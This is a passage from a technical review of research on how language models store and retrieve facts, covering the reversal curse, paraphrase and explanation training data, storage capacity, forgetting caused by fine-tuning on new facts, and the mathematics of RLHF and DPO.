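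Even the successful models did not seem to store a fact once in a form that worked in both directions. Inside Gemma, the representation of a fact was far from that of its reversal, and a linear classifier could not distinguish such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model had stored two separate entries, though a linear test could have missed a more complex link between them. Reading text in both directions does not fully prevent reversal failures either, since *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* cites such failures in models that fill in masked text.

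In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried an early remedy, which was to train on every text a second time with its words in reverse order but names and other chosen phrases intact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model about 100 invented couples. Instead of reversed text, they added sentences that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The model then answered about half of the reversed questions, compared with almost none before. The added sentences make the model predict "Alice", but never from her husband's name, "Bob", alone, so the result is compatible with Coda-Forno's. The method worked almost perfectly when each name was a single token, but only 10 per cent of the time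 with three-token names.

The reversal curse is now a moderate weakness in frontier models. Calderon and colleagues found it in 12 of the 13 models they tested. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its stored facts when asked in the order of the source text and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from nine percentage points to two. Web text probably states many of these facts in both orders, so the small gap doesn't show that GPT-5 could reverse a fact it had read in only one order.

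Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when they were multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk club lists Oasis as an option, so the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. Written reasoning might help in the same way, if the model suggests several bands and checks each one.

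### Explanations compared with paraphrases

In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of text best teaches material more complicated than simple facts such as a birthplace or an employer. They collected 36 documents: 12 computer science papers, 12 opinions from US federal appeal courts and 12 medical case reports. All were newer than the pretraining data of OLMo-2, the family of open models used in the study. The researchers also searched that data for each document's title and ten of its sentences, and found no matches.

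Language models then rewrote each document in two ways. Paraphrases changed the wording paragraph by paragraph. What Lee and colleagues call auxiliary views presented the same content as textbook chapters, blog posts, or questions and answers in the style of Stack Exchange. The researchers continued training OLMo-2 base models of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters for 100 steps, with some of this material in every step and ordinary pretraining text filling the rest. They compared four versions:

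- the original documents alone
- the originals and nine paraphrases of each
- the originals, the paraphrases and the auxiliary views
- the auxiliary views alone

All four contained the same number of tokens about the documents, so adding explanations meant repeating the originals less often.

Lee and colleagues then tested the model with factual questions, which asked for something the original stated directly, and inference questions, which required combining statements. For each kind, they measured the log probability of the exact missing words and accuracy on multiple-choice versions.

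In the setting closest to real pretraining, they resumed the 7-billion-parameter model from a late checkpoint with its original data stream, optimiser state and learning-rate schedule, using 1,024 sequences per batch. The table shows the results after 100 steps. Log probabilities closer to zero are better.

| Training text | Factual: log probability | Factual: multiple choice | Inference: log probability | Inference: multiple choice |
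|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (model before this training) | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
| Originals | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views alone | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

Paraphrases made almost no difference here. Auxiliary views improved accuracy on both kinds of question, even factual ones, whose answers came almost word for word from documents that now appeared less often in training. Training on auxiliary views alone gave the best multiple-choice results but the worst log probabilities of the four on factual questions. A model never trained on the original document is less likely to reproduce its exact phrases but can be better at recognising its content.

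These gains are real but modest. There were 4,515 factual multiple-choice questions, so a difference of three percentage points is unlikely to be chance. There were only 322 inference questions, so the gap between the last two rows is about five questions and could be chance. The models were also still far from producing the answers unaided, since a log probability of −10 corresponds to about one chance in 22,000. The documents were in every training step, including the last, so the experiment did not measure how much of the gain the models would lose once they stopped seeing the documents.

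The 1-billion-parameter model gained little from auxiliary views, but an advantage appeared at 7 billion parameters and increased up to 32 billion. Adding auxiliary views to paraphrases also improved the scores of five base models from other families, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points on factual multiple-choice questions. A trial with auxiliary views written by people showed the same trend with model size, though it covered only two documents.

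#### Why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrases

Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording helped greatly, whereas Lee and colleagues read Chang's experiments as showing that paraphrases made factual learning worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that batch size explains the disagreement. In a trial with six documents and 64 sequences per batch, a 7-billion-parameter model improved for about 20 repetitions of the original text, then got sharply worse as it overfitted. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40. At 256 sequences per batch, repeating the originals worked nearly as well as paraphrasing on inference questions and slightly better on factual ones.

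The proposed reason is that a larger batch contains more unrelated text, which prevents overfitting much as paraphrasing does. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 short sequences, and Chang and colleagues used 2,048 longer ones, so the two studies fit the pattern.

However, batch size is probably not the whole explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li's basic models were trained only on biographies, so a larger batch would not have added unrelated text. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether a model could answer new questions about a named person's attributes, while Chang and colleagues measured the probability of the missing words in a sentence. Paraphrases could matter much more for the first task than for the second, whatever the batch size.

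#### Did the generated texts give away the answers?

GPT-5-mini wrote the auxiliary views and a related model, GPT-5.4, wrote the test questions, so the views might have contained the test answers word for word. Lee and colleagues checked how many answers appeared at least once in each kind of text. For factual questions, the originals contained 70 per cent of the answers, the paraphrases 60 per cent and the auxiliary views only 33 per cent, so leaked wording can't easily explain the better factual results.

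The check is less conclusive for inference questions. Lee and colleagues write that auxiliary views contained the answers less often on every measure, but their figures show 51 per cent for both the auxiliary views and the originals. A search for exact words also can't detect an explanation that states an inference in different words. A textbook chapter might state a conclusion that the original paper leaves to the reader, and then the model would only need to recall it.

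The auxiliary views might instead have helped by passing on knowledge from a stronger model. To test this, Lee and colleagues generated new views with eleven model configurations. Factual accuracy after training stayed between 38.5 and 40.5 per cent, above the 37.7 per cent for paraphrases, and had no clear relation to the generating model's knowledge of the subject. The best result came from views by gpt-oss-20B, which had the least knowledge of it. This is good evidence that the benefit came from reorganising the documents' content. It is less clear how that changes what the trained model stores. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on paraphrases and auxiliary views together changed the feed-forward weights less than training on paraphrases alone. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a more compact encoding, but they did not test whether it caused the better answers.

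### How many facts fit into a model

To find out whether rewriting the same facts many times wastes a model's limited storage, researchers measure both the facts and the storage in bits. A choice between two equally likely options takes one bit, and a choice among D such options takes log₂ D bits, so knowing which of 500 companies employs someone takes about nine bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 20 million people. They used each model's loss on the names and attributes alone to calculate the minimum information it must have stored to predict them so well. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

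Capacity stayed close to 2 bits per parameter even when another language model rewrote each biography 40 times. It was slightly lower when each person had a single fixed text, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to the model using storage for sentence structure. Models without feed-forward layers also came close to 2 bits after 1,000 appearances, though they fell well behind after 100. This is further evidence that attention layers can store facts.

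Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models, with up to 20 million parameters, on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and since there is no pattern to learn, a model can predict it only by memorising it. They defined the amount memorised as

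bits needed to write down the data − bits needed with the model's help

and increased the amount of data until this number stopped rising. Average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter in a 16-bit number format and 3.83 in a 32-bit one, so doubling the size of each parameter added very little.

The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. Morris and colleagues counted every memorised token, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them. The amount of repetition differed too. A set of strings just large enough to fill Morris's 6.9-million-parameter model would have been repeated more than 50,000 times during training. Allen-Zhu and Li derived the lower estimate from the loss and used quantisation (storing weights less precisely) only as a further test, although Morris and colleagues describe the estimate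 as the result of quantisation. Reducing the weights to 8 bits lost almost no knowledge, while reducing them to 4 bits left about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises these results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.78 bits per parameter when its models memorised random labels. All these numbers describe what a particular training method achieved, so a model trained with a better method might store more.

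Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies allow a rough calculation for a model with 7 billion parameters. Five attributes are independent of one another:

- **Birth date:** 67,200 possibilities, or 16.0 bits
- **Birth city:** 200 possibilities, or 7.6 bits
- **University:** 300 possibilities, or 8.2 bits
- **Field of study:** 100 possibilities, or 6.6 bits
- **Employer:** 263 possibilities, or 8.0 bits

Together they take about 46.6 bits, or 9.3 bits per fact. At 2 bits per parameter, the model can hold 14 billion bits, enough for about 1.5 billion such facts. If each fact appears only 100 times, capacity falls to 1 bit per parameter, and the model could hold about 750 million.

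This estimate is optimistic because it extends the results to a model 14 times as large as any in the experiments, leaves out the cost of storing the names, and reserves no capacity for language or reasoning. Many real facts also take more bits because their answers don't come from a short list. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits would exceed all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, but they estimated this from word counts and did not measure it.

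The greatest loss of capacity came from mixing the biographies with useless text. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, which would leave room for only about 38 million facts in the 7-billion-parameter model. More repetition reduced the loss to a factor of 3 at 300 appearances and 1.3 at 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li also reduced the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 just by putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography. They suggest that adding a website's name to the start of each of its pages would have a similar effect, because the model could learn which sources are rich in facts.

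## What instruction tuning adds, and what it damages when its facts are new

Instruction tuning usually has the same loss as pretraining, except that it counts only the tokens of the example answer. For a question q and an answer made of the tokens a₁, a₂ and so on,

loss = −Σ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁; θ)

What instruction tuning teaches depends on what the base model already knows. Suppose an example asks where Paris is and gives the answer "France". If the model already gives "France" a probability of 0.7, its loss is only about 0.36, and the example teaches it little about Paris. The model can still learn that an answer follows a question and takes a certain form, a pattern the example shares with thousands of others. It can then apply that pattern to facts that never appear in the tuning data. Because nearly every example contains an answer, the model also learns to answer readily.

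Suppose the question is where Benedict is, the correct answer is "Hubbard County", and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.002. The loss is 6.2, and the surest way to reduce it is to store a new fact about Benedict in weights that already hold other facts. To find out what each kind of example does, researchers have to sort the examples by what the model already knew.

### Four levels of prior knowledge

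The standard sorting method comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They call it SliCK, for "sampling-based categorization of knowledge". A base model needs a few worked examples in its prompt before it will answer in the right format, and its answer can change with the choice of examples. So they asked each question with ten different sets of four examples. For each set they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token (the greedy answer), and 16 more answers with some randomness. That makes 170 attempts per question, which fall into four categories:

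| Category | Greedy answers | Random answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

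The questions came from EntityQuestions, a set built from Wikidata triples. 36 per cent of them were Unknown to PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, and 24 per cent were HighlyKnown.

SliCK measures whether a model can access a fact, so a fact labelled "Unknown" isn't necessarily absent. The model could have stored it and still failed all 170 times. In practice the label was fairly reliable. The model never answered more than 3.2 per cent of the Unknown test questions correctly, however Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned it.

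### Slow to learn, and harmful once learned

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on question sets of a fixed size and varied the share of Unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

Unknown examples took much longer to learn. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes over the data (epochs), when the model had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 epochs the model had learned every example, and the Unknown ones had done clear damage. A simple regression described the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

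test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. With half the set Unknown, the formula predicts that learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about four points, and measured accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent. When every training example was Unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6 per cent at the early peak to 55.8 per cent after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training set, though the coefficient there was smaller, at −3.0.

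These results made many researchers wary of using fine-tuning to teach facts, and according to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took the results into account when it built the instruction data for Llama 3. Although the results came from a single model, the main findings have since held up in others. The advice to stop training early has held up less well.

Tuning on facts the model knew less reliably gave better overall results than tuning on the facts it knew best. A model tuned only on MaybeKnown facts correctly answered 69.9 per cent of new MaybeKnown questions, compared with 60.1 per cent for one tuned only on HighlyKnown facts, and the two did about equally well on HighlyKnown questions. None of the tested facts was in the tuning data, so the gain came from better access to facts the model had already stored, not from storing new ones. This is also evidence against the strictest reading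 of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that tuning teaches only style and format.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found the same advantage for half-known facts in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They trained for one epoch and scored each model by its average accuracy over five levels of prior knowledge. Performance peaked at 240 examples for every type of fact. Their headline drop of up to 14 points with 1,920 examples compares training on 1,920 unknown facts with training on 240 half-known ones. For Llama 3 8B, their numbers imply that going from 240 to 1,920 examples lowered accuracy by nearly nine points when the facts were unknown and by less than two when they were half known.

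They also restored the most heavily altered weights to their original values. Undoing up to 90 per cent of the updates did not harm performance, and in some cases improved it by more than ten points. Most of the weight changes from fine-tuning were therefore unnecessary for answering the questions.

### What happens to held-out facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt the 2024 experiment with open models to look for the cause of the damage. Their main model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They used three groups of facts:

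- **Known:** 8,000 HighlyKnown facts in the training set, which show whether the model has learned the task.
- **Unknown:** 8,000 Unknown facts in the training set, which show how many new facts it has stored.
- **Held-out:** HighlyKnown facts of the same kinds that stay out of training, which show how many old answers survive.

In the first one or two epochs, the model learned to answer in the right format, and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent. Held-out accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When the new facts were left out of training, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent, so fine-tuning by itself did not cause the loss.

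Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B behaved the same way, ending 11 to 12 points below versions trained without new facts. Accuracy fell more where knowledge was less secure, by 18 to 19 points on held-out MaybeKnown facts in these two models and by 21 in the small one.

The opposite happened with WeaklyKnown facts. The small model answered about 15 per cent of them correctly before tuning. Training on new facts hardly changed that, but training only on Known facts reduced it to 4 or 5 per cent. Training on easy questions seems to make the model worse at retrieving facts it can barely access. This may be why Ye and colleagues saw some decline even with well-known training facts, since their score gives poorly known facts as much weight as well-known ones.

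Kaplan and colleagues then allowed training to change only some of the small model's weights:

| Weights that training could change | Unknown facts learned | Known facts correct | Held-out facts correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, no Unknown facts in training | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

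Training only the attention layers was enough for the model to learn the task but not the new facts. Training only the feed-forward layers led to nearly the same learning and the same forgetting as training the whole model. This fits the standard account of recall, in which feed-forward layers look up a subject's attributes.

Attention can also store facts. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training the whole attention block still caused forgetting because it let the model learn new facts. Only limiting training to one of the block's weight matrices protected against forgetting. In the small model's feed-forward layers, one group of weights learned 24 per cent of the new facts and another learned 9 per cent, with forgetting in proportion. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how much the model learns, regardless of which weights are trained.

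### Guessing, lack of room, or interference

There are three main explanations for why training a model on new facts damages its recall of old ones. The first is imitated guessing. If the training answers contain facts the model has not stored, it learns to produce plausible answers without using its stored facts, and then does so even on questions it could have answered correctly. The second is lack of capacity, where a nearly full model loses old facts as it stores new ones. The third is interference, where storing a new fact disturbs similar facts but not others.

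Kaplan and colleagues separated these explanations by inventing places and assigning each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the possible answers and the training method were identical, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. If guessing or capacity were the whole explanation, training on either kind of name should do similar damage.

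Training on a million new facts lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points when the subjects were name-like places, but by at most 4 points when they were random identifiers. Replacing the country names in the answers with invented names or random labels made little difference, so the damage depended on the subject rather than the answer.

The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of an invented name with random ones. They measured how close each kind was to real cities inside the base model, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two representations point the same way. Forgetting after 10,000 new facts rose in step with it:

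| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against a simple shortage of capacity, and a rough calculation supports the same conclusion. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 3 billion bits. Assigning a million places to some 200 countries takes less than 8 million bits, not counting the bits needed to store the names.

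The case against guessing as an explanation is weaker. A model might learn to guess only about things that look like place names, and that habit would spread to Milan from Bergadena but not from Loc_fcfb46ee, producing the same graded result. The experiment also covered only one relation, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found some damage across quite different kinds of question.

Kaplan and colleagues back up the interference account with a simple model of memory. It represents each subject x by a vector kₓ (its key) and each possible answer y by a vector u_y. A single matrix W links them, and the model gives the answer with the highest score, u_y · W kₓ. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes W, and so changes every answer's score for Milan as well:

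change in score of y for Milan = η × [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] × [k_Bergadena · k_Milan]

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. The larger it is, the more the update for Bergadena also pushes Milan towards Greece. An overlap of zero leaves Milan unchanged. One push rarely matters, but thousands can add up until "Greece" overtakes "Italy". The model should first lose facts whose correct answer only narrowly leads the next most likely one, which fits the larger losses among MaybeKnown facts.

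The model gets the order of the four kinds of name right, but its equations give the wrong result when used with the similarities in the table. They make forgetting depend on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. This product is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers did less damage. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative, and forgetting probably depends on some kind of overlap other than the plain similarity they measured.

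### Learning new facts with less forgetting

If new facts are not needed, developers can simply prevent the model from learning them, for example by freezing its feed-forward layers. For cases where they are needed, Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on Known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy as the "teacher". Training then continued on Known and Unknown facts together with an extra term in the loss:

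loss = answer loss + λ × KL(teacher's predictions ‖ model's predictions)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The model can still make "Greece" the top answer for Bergadena, but changing its other predictions more than necessary increases the penalty.

With this term, held-out accuracy ended at 90.8 per cent instead of 78.0, and the model still learned 93.4 per cent of the new facts. Methods that limit changes to the weights did less well. The best of them, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, kept held-out accuracy at 83.4 per cent. Only a small part of the predictions needed protecting. Applying the penalty to just the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked as well as applying it to all tokens, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

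Real instruction data rarely consists of bare facts, so the researchers repeated the test on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Another language model found the facts in the examples and wrote questions about them. The researchers tracked 229 of the facts that the base model already knew well. A judge model compared the tuned model's responses to 200 instructions with reference answers.

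| Training | Responses preferred to the reference | Held-out facts correct at the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard instruction tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Standard tuning raised factual accuracy to 86.9 per cent after three epochs, then lowered it to 79.5 per cent after five. The rise is consistent with better access to stored facts. The fall amounts to about 17 questions, but the final result is only about six questions below the base model, too few to show a net loss. The small differences in preferred responses are also uncertain, because repeated tests of the same base model varied by two points.

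### Are the old facts erased?

Kaplan and colleagues measured only the answers, and they accept that some of the errors may be failures of recall.

Zucchet and colleagues examined stored associations more directly in their models trained on invented biographies. When they fine-tuned a model on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the original biographies into the tuning data helped it recover but didn't prevent the early collapse. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining caused no collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

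Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the damage is mainly to the associations in the feed-forward layers. The model's attention patterns, which direct its lookup to the name, barely changed during tuning. They then trained a tiny feed-forward network, with 256 hidden units and no attention, to link 8,192 random keys to values. Adding new pairs damaged the old ones in much the same way. This shows that such damage can happen without attention, but not that attention plays no part in a full language model.

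Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that attention plays a part. They first taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B about 2,000 invented people, then tuned it on questions about half of them and tested it on the other half. In some versions of the experiment, all the tuning questions about one attribute, such as university, were about people the model had never encountered. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, and the model's attention to the person's name weakened. The damage shrank when the researchers added a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers. But an attention layer's output depends on the feed-forward layers before it, so the penalty also restricts changes there. The result therefore doesn't show which component fails first.

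Another of their experiments is more informative about erasure. They tuned a model on entirely new facts and added questions about known people only at the end. When these questions made up 20 per cent of the data, the model performed almost as well as one trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same questions into the rest of the data worked less well. The late questions did not contain the tested facts, so the model cannot have relearned those facts and must have kept them through the earlier training.

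*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports an even clearer case, in which a small transformer lost its recall of old facts when it was tuned on new ones, then regained it as tuning continued, without further training on the old ones. The paper's explanation is that tuning first moves all the old representations together, which hides the facts without erasing them. Recall later declined again, more slowly. In a pretrained language model, recall recovered only when the new subjects gave no clue to their answers.

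Much of what Zucchet and colleagues saw is therefore better described as corruption than erasure. The two are hard to tell apart in the first few hundred steps, and a model can show one after the other.

Dang and colleagues also tested what makes damage spread between tasks by training on new facts in one reasoning task and testing on variants of it. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on variants with similar wording, whether or not the meaning was the same, and by 6 to 7 points on variants with different wording. Kaplan and colleagues describe their effect as semantic overlap, but "Bergadena" has no meaning beyond its borrowed pieces, so shared wording may explain much of both results.

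### Fitting the training answers to the model

Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning changes the answers, rather than the training method, so that they contain only what the base model knows. Gekhman and colleagues tried the simplest versions, deleting Unknown examples or replacing their answers with "I don't know". Replacing the answers removed the decline from long training, but the model then answered only 56 to 59 per cent of the questions.

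Long answers make this harder because one answer can mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B on detailed answers written by people. As they increased this data tenfold, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5 to 50.2 per cent. When they removed the quarter of claims with the highest model uncertainty, adding data made the model more truthful. But a judge model told to ignore accuracy rated the resulting answers less helpful.

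The damage appeared within three epochs, whereas Gekhman and colleagues had found new facts harmless at the early performance peak, after five to ten epochs. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this difference, but stopping early is not a reliable safeguard for long answers.

Removing claims also makes answers shorter, and shorter answers tend to contain fewer errors. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) controlled for this by keeping the number of claims in each training answer equal across methods. It compared reference text from Wikipedia with text written by the model itself, and two ways of filtering out doubtful claims. One checked them against the reference text. The other used a probe trained to predict from the model's internal state whether a claim is true. The table gives the share of correct claims in biographies written by Mistral 7B after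 each kind of training:

| Training text | Filter | Correct claims |
|---|---|---:|
| Wikipedia | None | 54.9% |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9% |
| The model's own | Random | 53.4% |
| The model's own | Checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% |
| The model's own | Probe | 76.6% |

Surprisingly, text the model had written worked better than correct text from Wikipedia, provided that doubtful claims were filtered out. Filtering with the probe worked better than checking claims against Wikipedia, even though the probe let more false claims through. The probe had learned from labelled examples about other people, so the method still needs some outside information.

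Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several methods on the same 3,468 conversations, using Qwen3 4B. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, splits each human-written answer into claims and asks the base model five questions about each claim, with two attempts per question. It keeps a claim if at least two questions get a correct answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. Another model then rewrites the answer without the rest, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. The table shows how the tuned models did when asked for 500 biographies:

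| Training answers | Claims supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original human answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| The model's own, unfiltered | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| The model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Human answers without low-confidence claims | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Human answers after Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite gave the most accurate biographies, but the model refused half of the requests and made half as many supported claims. Going by these figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. Wu and colleagues' method, which removes low-confidence claims, cut unsupported claims by about a third while losing almost no supported ones. Which method is better depends on how harmful a false claim is compared with a missing one.

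In both comparisons, training on a model's own text was no remedy without a good filter. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* found that the model's own text makes better training material than human text when the same probe filters both. Becker and colleagues got their best result from human answers, but they didn't apply their recall test to the model's own text, so the two findings don't yet directly contradict each other.

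Filtering can also conflict with the finding that half-known facts make the best training examples, because a filter that kept only the facts the model knows best would discard the half-known ones. Recall Rewrite avoids much of this problem because its standard is lenient, and it kept 79 per cent of the claims that depended on factual knowledge.

To test whether known claims caused the improvement, Becker and colleagues varied the proportion of known claims in the training data while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. In the model's biographies, 39.1 per cent of claims were supported after training with only unknown claims, 39.5 per cent with equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and 51.8 per cent with only known claims. The model refused 4, 13 and 214 times respectively, although each training set contained 302 refusals.

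Imitated guessing explains that jump in refusals more easily than interference between stored facts does. When the example answers contain only things the model knows, it can learn to answer when it knows something and refuse when it doesn't. When they also contain things it doesn't know, the same refusals give it no consistent rule for when to answer.

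## What learning from human preferences changes

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate given answers, while preference training uses judgments of answers, which in RLHF the model has written itself. Preference training is therefore likely to be a poor way to teach a model facts it has never seen, but it may be a good way to bring out facts the model has stored but rarely produces. The mathematics of the method makes this expectation more precise.

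### From comparisons to a reward

A labeller who compares two answers only indicates which is better. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, so developers fit one to the comparisons. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the standard method, which borrows from older models of how people choose between, for example, means of transport. Each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and the labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

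P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95 per cent. The reward model learns to make the labellers' actual choices probable. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, its loss is

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

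This loss has no term for whether an answer is true. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a labeller who is asked for the capital of Australia and prefers a confident sentence about Sydney to the plain answer "Canberra". A reward model trained on many such choices would give the false answer the higher reward.

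RLHF then trains the language model, written π, to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually after instruction tuning. The KL divergence again measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that scores well.

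### The best result the objective allows

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. With this in place of r(y), the objective becomes

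β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is π*. Under π*, the probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose the right answer has a reward of 1 and every other answer has 0. With β = 0.3, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by exp(1/0.3), or about 28. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000.

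| Probability of the right answer before | After, with β = 0.3 | After, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 76% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 22% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.003% | 2.2% |

Learning from human preferences can turn an answer the model already gives fairly often into its usual answer, but an answer it almost never gives stays rare unless the penalty is weak. Some correct answers start with a probability far below one in a million. When Liu and colleagues asked a model what Yungay is the capital of, the correct answer, "Yungay Province", ranked 29th among its candidates, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³, which is so low that multiplying it by 22,000 makes no practical difference.

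DPO uses the same formula in reverse. If the optimum follows from the reward, the reward difference between two answers also follows from the optimum:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β log(π*(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π*(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))

Z has dropped out because both answers belong to the same prompt. This matters because nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible text. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss, with the model in training in place of π*, gives

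DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)])

Developers can minimise this directly on a fixed set of pairs, without sampling new answers during training.

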